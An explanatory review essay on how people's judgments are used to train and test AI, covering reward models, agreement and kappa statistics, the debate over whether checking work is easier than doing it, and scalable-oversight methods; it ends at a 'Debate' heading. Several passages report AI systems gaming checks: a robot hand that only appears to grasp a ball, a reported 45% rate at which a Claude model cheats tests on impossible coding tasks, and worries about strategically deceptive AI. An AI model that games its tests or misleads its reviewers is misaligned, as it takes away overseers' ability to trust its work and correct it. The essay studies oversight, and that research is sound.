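# The cost and reliability of human judgment on long, multi-step and physical AI tasks

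## How people's judgments are used to train and test AI

Much of what people want from an AI system is hard to write down as a rule that a computer could check. For example, no short program can tell whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether a robot has cleaned a table properly, though most people can tell when they look. Developers therefore collect people's judgments in bulk. They use them to train a system, by rewarding the kind of output that people favored, and to test it, by counting how often people pick its output over another system's.

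People usually judge AI outputs by pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better. Most comparisons are outcome judgments, which assess the finished result rather than the steps that led to it. If an AI agent or a robot did the work, the judge may also see its trajectory, a full step-by-step record of what it did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores, which is a practical reason to ask for a choice instead of a mark out of ten.

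### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error against a numerical score. It can involve thousands of hours of behavior, too much to pay people to score in full. Developers therefore use a limited number of human judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an output. The reward model then scores outputs during training in place of the human judges.

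Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, laid out the procedure in a form that later work on language models followed. Their team at the AI company OpenAI wanted a model that would summarize posts from the forum site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each post they drew candidate summaries from several sources, and a hired labeler picked the better of two. They then took a language model, gave it a new last layer that puts out a single number, the reward r, and trained it to give the higher number to the summary the labeler had picked. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the choices:

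P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. Since exp(1 − 2) is 0.37, the formula predicts a 1/1.37, or 73%, chance that a labeler picks A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty, and the size of the adjustment equals the probability the model gave to the summary the labeler rejected. An unexpected choice of B therefore changes the scores more (0.73) than an expected choice of A (0.27). If labelers keep picking A 73% of the time, the adjustments cancel out and the gap between the scores stays at 1. If they pick A 90% of the time, the gap widens until it reaches the logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

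Only the gap between the two reward scores affects the predicted win rate; adding 100 to both changes nothing. Chess ratings work the same way, so the same arithmetic is useful for testing models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to chat with two models from the AI company Anthropic at once, then converted the win rates into Elo points, the chess scale. A one-point gap in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. The researchers also compared the predicted percentages with people's actual choices, and the two matched closely for comparisons of helpfulness.

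The formula assumes that people stop making mistakes once the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

The last step doesn't use labelers. The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty lowers the score more as the language model moves further from its starting point, because the reward model was trained only on summaries of a certain kind and its scores tell us little about anything else. As Stiennon and colleagues trained more heavily against an early reward model, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

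For the same reason, developers can't collect all their judgments at the start. Christiano and colleagues tried that on the video game Pong, and sometimes got a player that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to endless rallies. Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly every week for about five weeks and sent each new version back to the workers for fresh comparisons.

### Seconds of video

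The 2017 experiment by OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind made human feedback look affordable for this kind of training. It covered eight tasks for simulated robots and seven Atari games. Contractors read a sentence or two about the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds to judge each pair. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, so each task or game took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did in training.

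On the robot tasks, training on human feedback nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Results on the games were more mixed. In Qbert, training on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Human feedback also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which nobody had a scoring rule, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

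The team chose the shortest clips for which judging time rose roughly linearly with clip length. With very short clips, judges spent a while working out what was going on. Longer clips were more useful for training but less useful per frame, so extra length added judging time at a steady rate while adding less and less training value.

The relationship between clip length and judging time in clips of a few seconds may well not hold for hour-long recordings. But if judges have to watch at close to normal speed, comparing two hour-long recordings takes an hour or two. At that rate, the 700 comparisons that trained a simulated robot in 2017 would take 700 to 1,400 hours, which at the upper end is most of a working year.

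### What a short text comparison costs

The method's main use shifted from video games to text, and the number of comparisons grew. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which took "thousands of labeler hours"; even two thousand hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison. Bai and colleagues gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, got more comparisons from each sitting by having labelers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but this saves less work than it appears to, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the quirks of the particular examples and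 doing worse on new ones.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed human judgments directly. In the study, 21 people each judged 100 items from each of two sets of chat conversations, taking an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgment (the median was 47 to 48). Explaining a judgment aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. A minute is therefore a fair baseline for a short comparison if people don't have to explain their reasons.

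Comparing two answers can take a long time, even when they are only text. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used deliberately hard queries with two long answers each, and judges took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between them. Having the judges also mark the passages they liked and disliked raised this to only 455 seconds, so most of the time went into reading the answers carefully.

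*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) is a good recent source on the volume and price of human judgments. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technique AI search engines use to write answers from the documents they find. The study used 1,352 pairs of such answers, each answer about 250 words long. Five people judged every pair on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow and which was better overall, for a total of 47,320 judgments from 420 people. A batch of 15 pairs took 25 minutes on average, or about 100 seconds a pair for all seven questions. Gienapp and colleagues give the cost as 6 cents a judgment and 30 cents for a label that combines five people's judgments. The full bill, including pilot studies, fees and tax, was $3,672.54, which works out to about 8 cents a judgment. These judgments are cheap because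 an ordinary crowdworker can read and compare two answers, about 500 words in total, in a couple of minutes.

### Agreement and accuracy

Assessing whether the opinion is any good requires distinguishing agreement from accuracy. *Agreement* is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same item. *Accuracy* is how often a judge's verdict matches the truth, which can be measured only if there is some other way of knowing the truth. The literature isn't careful about this distinction. Stiennon and colleagues describe checking "labeler accuracy" by comparing labelers' picks with the researchers' own, which measures agreement. The "accuracy" of a reward model also usually means agreement, since it measures how often the model predicts the labelers' picks.

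Most studies report agreement between judgments. Besides those above, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared single judges' opinions of answers to written instructions with the majority opinion of three other judges. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days.

| Who agreed with whom | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler with labeler (Stiennon and colleagues) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 72% |
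| Researcher with researcher (same study) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% |
| Labeler with researcher (same study) | Summaries of Reddit posts | 77% |
| Labeler with labeler (Ouyang and colleagues) | Answers to varied prompts | 73% in the main group, 77% in a second group |
| Crowdworker with researcher (Bai and colleagues) | Chat replies | 63% |
| One person with the majority of three (*AlpacaFarm*) | Answers to instructions | 66% |
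| A person with their own verdict three days earlier (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Chatbot answers | 68% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these figures show less agreement than they seem to. The last row, based on only 75 comparisons, suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from individuals judging inconsistently. Some of that inconsistency comes from close calls. In that study, people repeated their strong preferences 74% of the time and their slight ones 59%. On the Reddit summaries, agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest pairs and weakest labelers to 85% for the easiest pairs and best labelers, and researchers who discussed a pair agreed about 95% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per comparison because they preferred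 labeling three comparisons once to labeling one comparison three times.

The coin toss is also the reason for *kappa*, or chance-corrected agreement, which is agreement beyond what two judges would reach by chance given how often each verdict occurs:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

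In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items and agreed on 99.5% of them, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was exactly zero. One had accepted all 200 pairs and the other 199, so chance alone would produce 99.5% agreement, and the figure is no evidence that they could spot a bad pair. Human preference data can also have a low kappa for more ordinary reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) computed kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two collections of comparisons, using a version that also counts how strongly people preferred one answer.

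Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is closely related to kappa but handles more than two judges. For comparisons between pairs of answers, alpha was 0.19 before any filtering. It rose to 0.41 when they removed about the weakest quarter of the judges, and to 0.48 when they also removed the fifth of the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. Some of that rise comes from the method, which identifies weak judges partly by their disagreement with the others. Still, judges agreed much more on comparisons than on scores for single answers, where alpha reached only 0.21 after the same filtering of judges.

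If two judges are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then implies that each judge is right about 84% of the time, which is respectable. But this estimate depends on independence, and judges who share a blind spot can agree every time while always being wrong. Bai and colleagues came across a mild case of this. They told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have checked with a click. Such workers may agree with each other, and a reward model that predicts their judgments accurately will reproduce the mistake.

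### When the real verdict is too expensive

Long work makes it harder for judges to agree and to be accurate. Two people comparing a pair of two-sentence summaries will both read all of the text, but given a week's worth of code, they will probably sample it, and may sample different parts. This lowers agreement, though not necessarily by much, since the experts on research reports agreed about as often as the labelers on Reddit summaries. Accuracy is the bigger worry, because judges can agree with each other and still all miss a fault in a part that none of them opened. The experts' 71.4% agreement rate doesn't show how accurate they were, because nobody had an independent way of knowing which report was better.

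More time would prevent some of these errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes simple mistakes, which people make for lack of time or attention, from misjudgments on difficult tasks, which people can make even with all the information and plenty of time. Training makes any such errors worse because it rewards whatever the judges approve, as with the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

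The problem is generally called *scalable oversight*, a name that goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Its makers really care about how happy the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail," but nobody can spend that long on every training example. Training therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass both checks by pushing the mess under the rug.

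Amodei and colleagues suggested letting the system see its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts while still judging it by that reward on all of them. The system would have to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. The version they found most interesting also let the system ask for the true reward wherever it would help most. Christiano and colleagues tried something similar a year later. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than picking clips at random.

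In the 2016 problem, a person could give the right verdict, but getting verdicts often enough was too expensive. Later definitions added cases where the person can't give the right verdict at all. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the task as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both difficulties under the same heading. Scalable oversight now covers any method meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge cheaply or correctly without help.

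*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects human oversight to remain too expensive to apply to every action of a very capable system, even if better methods make each judgment sound. It expects cheaper AI models to increasingly do most of the judging, though they will be less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace and usually less capable than the systems they judge.

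## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

Every plan for making human judgment affordable on long tasks depends on people being able to judge work with less effort than it takes to do it. The *review ratio* is the time a competent person needs to judge the work divided by the time a competent person needs to do it. At a ratio of 0.01, an hour of judging covers a hundred hours of work, while at a ratio of 1, a developer who wants a sound verdict on a week of engineering has to pay for a second week. AI researchers have argued for years about which of these is closer to the usual case, mostly under the slogan "verification is easier than generation."

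### The case that checking is easier

Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiment with video clips, has made the best-known case that checking work is easier than doing it. In 2018 he and colleagues at DeepMind published a research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which assumed that for many tasks people can evaluate results more easily than produce the right behavior. They proposed a method called recursive reward modeling, which trains AI systems on tasks that people can judge, uses those systems to help people judge harder tasks, and repeats the process.

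Leike defended the assumption that checking work is easier than doing it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), mostly with examples from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a soccer match, though few could play at that level. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Companies decide whom to promote or fire with far less effort than employees put into their jobs. Leike argues that if those decisions were no better than random, companies that put no effort into them would outcompete the rest.

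Leike gives numbers for one example, academic research. He estimates that a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about three hours each on it, a review ratio of roughly 0.01. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike calls incredibly high. The figure is less impressive after correcting for chance. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.39. Two committees can also agree because the same polished but mistaken paper misled them both. Reviewers do seem to get real information for about a hundredth of the effort of writing a paper, which supports Leike's point, but their verdicts are far from dependable.

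Leike wants AI to do most alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) while people judge the results, so he cares whether such research is easier to judge than to do. He adds that if it isn't, human researchers are in trouble too, since whoever found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. That is a good reason to hope that judging is easier, but not evidence that it is, and people also get convinced by solutions that don't work.

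The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how hard work is to check, compared with doing it, varies from task to task. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition math problem, and with a thorough set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it.

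Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

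Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve works on this kind of problem by proposing and testing many solutions. A person's verdict on a week of work fails the second and third conditions (speed and scalability), and often the first and fourth (objectivity and low noise) too. Wei's law therefore predicts that it will be harder to train AI on work that a person has to judge than on problems like packing hexagons.

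### The analogy with NP problems

Part of the slogan's appeal comes from computer science. One example is the problem of finding numbers in the list 12, 19, 23, 34, 41, 58, 71 and 76 that add up to exactly 129. There are 256 possible selections, and a person with no better method would try them until one worked. But checking a suggested answer, such as 12, 19, 23, 34 and 41, takes only four additions. The gap grows quickly with the length of the list. Forty numbers allow about a trillion selections, but checking any one of them still takes at most 39 additions.

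NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Internet security relies on a similar gap. Checking a proposed pair of 1000-digit prime factors takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*).

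Leike cites P and NP to support his principle. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) replied that this is close to circular. NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the example shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether any given program halts.

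The list of numbers also shows where the analogy stops. Suppose somebody claims that no selection adds up to 120. The claim is true, but there is no selection to point to as proof, so a checker has to rule out the alternatives. Or suppose somebody offers the five numbers above as the *shortest* way to reach 129. Four additions confirm the total, but they don't help with the question of whether a shorter way exists. (It does: 58 and 71.)

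A checker can confirm that a solution works by looking only at the solution, but confirming that it has no hidden fault, or that nothing better exists, requires considering everything that might be wrong with it or might have been chosen instead. Computer scientists put claims like "no selection adds up to 120" in a class called co-NP, and they know of no quick way to check them in general. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden dangerous message, which isn't easy even when the checker can see the whole plan.

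### Faults that buyers can't see

Wentworth gives everyday examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post on where he disagrees with Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 experiment. Wentworth thinks that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For instance, a desk and screen can hold the neck at an awkward angle, but the soreness comes much later and the cause isn't obvious. Similarly, the owner of a single-hose portable air conditioner feels cold air coming out of the front, but may not realize that the machine is also blowing room air out of the window, which draws warm air in from elsewhere.

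Since buyers don't notice these faults, makers lose no sales by leaving them in. Training AI on human judgments creates the same incentive. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect this to make AI-written research harder to review than human research, because training for reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they catch and leaves mostly those they miss. The researchers also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

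In some of Wentworth's examples, the buyer can't say what the check should be. A person choosing a fridge wants the best one for their long-term values, but nobody can write that down precisely enough to test. Someone who pays a contractor for a large piece of code could in principle use formal verification, in which a computer proves that the code meets a specification, but writing the specification is often at least as much work as writing the code. Wentworth concludes that delegation goes wrong mostly because the person delegating doesn't know what to look for, and he expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI.

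Leike had already conceded part of this. He notes that people who buy nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without expensive lab equipment, and that the market is often full of bad ones. He also points out that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. When he made this point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member objected that digital signatures work the other way round, since hardly anyone can produce one but everyone can check it. He also accepts that people may find work much harder to check when its maker is trying to deceive them. If a reviewer suspects that code is malicious, and so can't safely run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

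### The replies

Christiano answered the halting example with an analogy in the comments on Wentworth's 2022 post. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. You don't need a precise instrument, because you can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

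Sending work back helps when judges know they can't tell whether it is correct, but not when they are confident and wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map. It looked fine, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

Wentworth replied that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would think themselves competent to review. Christiano answered that with those stakes, nobody would be competent to write a paper either. He thought delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that AI can raise that chance. For example, it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm one that somebody points out.

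Christiano asked for examples of security holes that people can't confirm even when shown where to look. Wentworth suggested contests for deliberately confusing code, and noted that juries hear both lawyers and still get cases wrong. Christiano had looked at results from one contest for code with hidden malicious behavior, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. That is evidence for his narrower claim that people can confirm a flaw once it is pointed out. But another commenter pointed out that a judge can keep confirming faults without ever knowing that none are left.

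Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection to the 2024 post. He wrote that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is *easy*, when the actual claim is that checking is *easier* than doing. A fridge with hidden faults counts against that claim only if building a better fridge is easier than noticing the faults. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, accused Wentworth of moving from "some properties are hard to check" to "most of the important ones are." Wentworth denied needing the stronger claim. He thinks people can't safely outsource the work if their survival depends on even one property that they can't check, such as whether an AI is strategically deceiving them.

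Shah is right about the slogan, but checking work can be easier than doing it and still be too expensive. For example, judging a month of work in a week takes about a quarter of the time the work did, but that is still a week of someone's time for each judgment.

### Four questions for a judge

A programmer in the 2024 discussion described how the answer changes with the question. He can review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could build it. He often can't say whether it was the right feature to build unless he knows the plan for the whole project. After a few months he can see whether users like it, and he still may not know whether the company is going in the right direction. People who ask whether checking is easier than doing may have any of at least four questions in mind:

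1. Does the work meet the stated test?
2. Is it better than another piece of work?
3. Is it free of serious faults?
4. Will it turn out well later?

Leike and Wei are right that checking work is easier than doing it when there is a stated test that is cheap to run. Some alignment research now has such tests. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in AI models, and scored the results on safety benchmarks. On deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Someone still has to write the test, which can be expensive, although one test can then score any number of attempts. Passing also shows only that the work does what the test checks. A layperson can quickly check that a website like Instagram loads photos, but not that it stores passwords safely, so Wei's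 claim that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site is working properly is only partly true. AI systems also sometimes cheat to pass. Bowkis and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time when a coding task is impossible.

Most of Leike's everyday examples are comparisons, and his argument holds for any quality that the judge can see or try out. A shopper can prefer one of two phones without knowing what a perfect phone would be like. But the preferred phone may share a fault with the rejected one, and a third may be better than both. If the two options differ mainly in something the judge can't see, the judge may well pick the worse one. For example, a person who tries two office chairs for five minutes will choose the one that is more comfortable in that time, even if it would be less comfortable over a full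 day.

Wentworth has the better argument about serious faults, though how much it matters depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Suppose one piece of work in five has a serious fault, and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of these and never rejects good work. About 2.4% of the approved work will still be faulty, down from 20% before review. Christiano's "meaningful chance" of catching bad work is therefore probably enough for a photo-sharing app, but far from enough for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

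Nobody can fully check in advance whether work will turn out well, and the person who did it usually doesn't know either. Leike describes a hypothetical AI that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain the prediction. People would have to run trials, which would miss any side effects that took long enough to appear. When a commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post couldn't think of many technical research tasks that take months or years to check, an engineer replied with a list that included zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. All of them looked good until people had built and sold them, sometimes for decades.

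In most fields people put up with this, because they can survive the failures and learn from them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research on very capable AI is different because researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. If that judgment is too optimistic, they may find out only after releasing the system.

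## The view that judges need smaller pieces and AI help

Leike and Christiano think that checking work is easier than doing it, but neither expects a person to check a month of work alone. They want to divide the work into pieces that a person can judge in minutes, and to have AI models point out what deserves attention. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives software as an example. Confirming a bug is easier than finding one, so people can train a model to report bugs and then use its reports to judge whole programs. Repeating this with harder and harder tasks is called recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018.

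Leike took part in four OpenAI studies, published from 2021 to 2024, that tested parts of this plan with hired labelers. The AI models are long out of date, but the studies also measured what people can judge and how long it takes them, which has changed much less.

### Judging a summary without reading the book

Someone who wants to know whether a summary of a novel is any good normally has to read the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that this took their labelers over 12 hours on average. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize books in stages so that people could judge its work without reading them:

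1. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (some 450 words). The model summarized each passage. Labelers read the passage, along with summaries of what came before, and compared two summaries of it.
2. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into one text, and the model summarized that. Labelers at this level read the joined summaries instead of the book.
3. The program joined the new summaries, up to eight at a time, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took four rounds of summarizing in all.

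Labelers took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to make each comparison. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so the reading time was split among them, and the average fell to about 1.8 minutes per comparison. Reading and summarizing a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller summarizing tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that the hours they spent on 100,000 small tasks would have been enough to read and summarize at most 2,000 books.

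The time saved depends on judging only a sample of the pieces. Reading all 200 passages of one book, at two and a half minutes each, would still take over eight hours. But judging one passage helps train the model to summarize passages in general, so nobody has to judge them all. This saves a lot of time in training, but much less for a manager who needs a verdict on one particular piece of work.

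To test the final summaries, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, too new to be in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better. The best model's summaries were much worse on average than the human-written ones, but about one in twenty scored 6 out of 7, a score that labelers also gave to some human-written summaries. Labelers complained that the model mixed up characters and missed what was important. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

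Splitting the book caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance, but a labeler who saw only the passage couldn't have known that. Labelers at the higher levels couldn't correct such a mistake either, because they judged each summary only against the summaries below it. Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors. They liked the idea of letting labelers consult the book when something looked wrong, but this would have made the labelers' task harder, and the models of the time could take in only short texts. Human judges still need the book split up, although current models no longer do because they can read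 a whole novel at once.

Splitting a task can also lose things that no single piece contains. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up over a novel through details too minor for a chapter summary. In software, two parts can each work alone but fail together because they measure distance in different units.

### Marking each step

A solution to a math problem divides more naturally than a novel, because each line should follow from the ones before. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labelers mark each step of solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4 as positive (correct and helpful), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral. For nearly all the solutions, the labelers stopped at the first negative step. This is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which uses only the final result. The team collected 1,085,590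 labels on 101,599 solutions. After discarding the unusable ones, it trained on about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or nearly 11 labels per solution.

The reward model learned to predict the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied these chances to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 90%. If one of the ten drops to 20%, the score falls to about 18%, and a reader can see from the separate numbers which step lowered it.

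For the main test, the language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and a computer checked the final answer, which was correct for 78.2% of problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in math, physics and chemistry, a reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained only on final answers. These two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team also ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions, with the large reward model labeling them instead of people. Training on step labels again gave better results at every amount of data tested.

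Lightman and colleagues argue that labeling steps costs about as much as judging outcomes. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to read until the first mistake anyway, and marking where it is adds little work. The problems in their study had answer keys, though, so a computer could judge the outcomes for free and the human step labels were an extra expense.

The answer keys also made the labelers' work easier and more useful. Labelers could see the correct final answer while they worked. The team mostly showed them solutions that the reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since these had to contain a mistake that the model had missed. In the smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions. A research report or a week of engineering usually has no answer key to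 guide labelers or to help select which work they should label.

Much of the later work on step supervision has tried to do without human labels. A common method has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that automatic methods have mostly needed to know that answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the task's outcome. The step labels then depend on judging the outcome, which is the expensive part of judging long work.

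Two small audits compared automatic step labels with human judgments. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), researchers inspected 450 labels and corrected 46 (about 10%). They saw each label before judging it, so they may have let some doubtful ones stand. For *PRO-Step* (2026), the research team labeled 50 trajectories of a system that answers questions by searching documents, and agreed with an AI labeler on 84% of the steps. In a separate audit by leading AI models, agreement varied by type of step. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. It was only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, which is common in long tasks and requires the labeler to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful.

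### Critiques written by AI

Saunders and colleagues tested whether an AI model could help people find faults in short summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. For every question, they used one summary by the model, one that a labeler wrote honestly, and one in which the same labeler deliberately hid a flaw. Other labelers then listed all the faults they could find. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Because the writer of the misleading summary had recorded the hidden flaw, the researchers could measure accuracy and not just agreement.

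| Measure | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found (misleading summaries) | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model's summaries in which labelers found any fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The labelers found far more flaws when they had AI critiques to help them, and the share of bad critiques among those they wrote hardly changed. They took slightly longer with help because they had more flaws to write down, and they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

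When asked only whether a summary had a flaw, the model also seemed able to detect some flaws that its critiques didn't explain. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap between detecting and explaining flaws narrowed as models got larger. The gap matters for human judges because a general warning that something is wrong is much harder to confirm than a particular fault.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticize code written by AI. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless," mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. But they also reported bugs that didn't exist,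 which could mislead a reviewer into making a new mistake.

Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. By 2024, then, the contractors mainly helped by rejecting false alarms. That is worth paying for, but it leaves the bugs that the model misses uncaught.

### Debate

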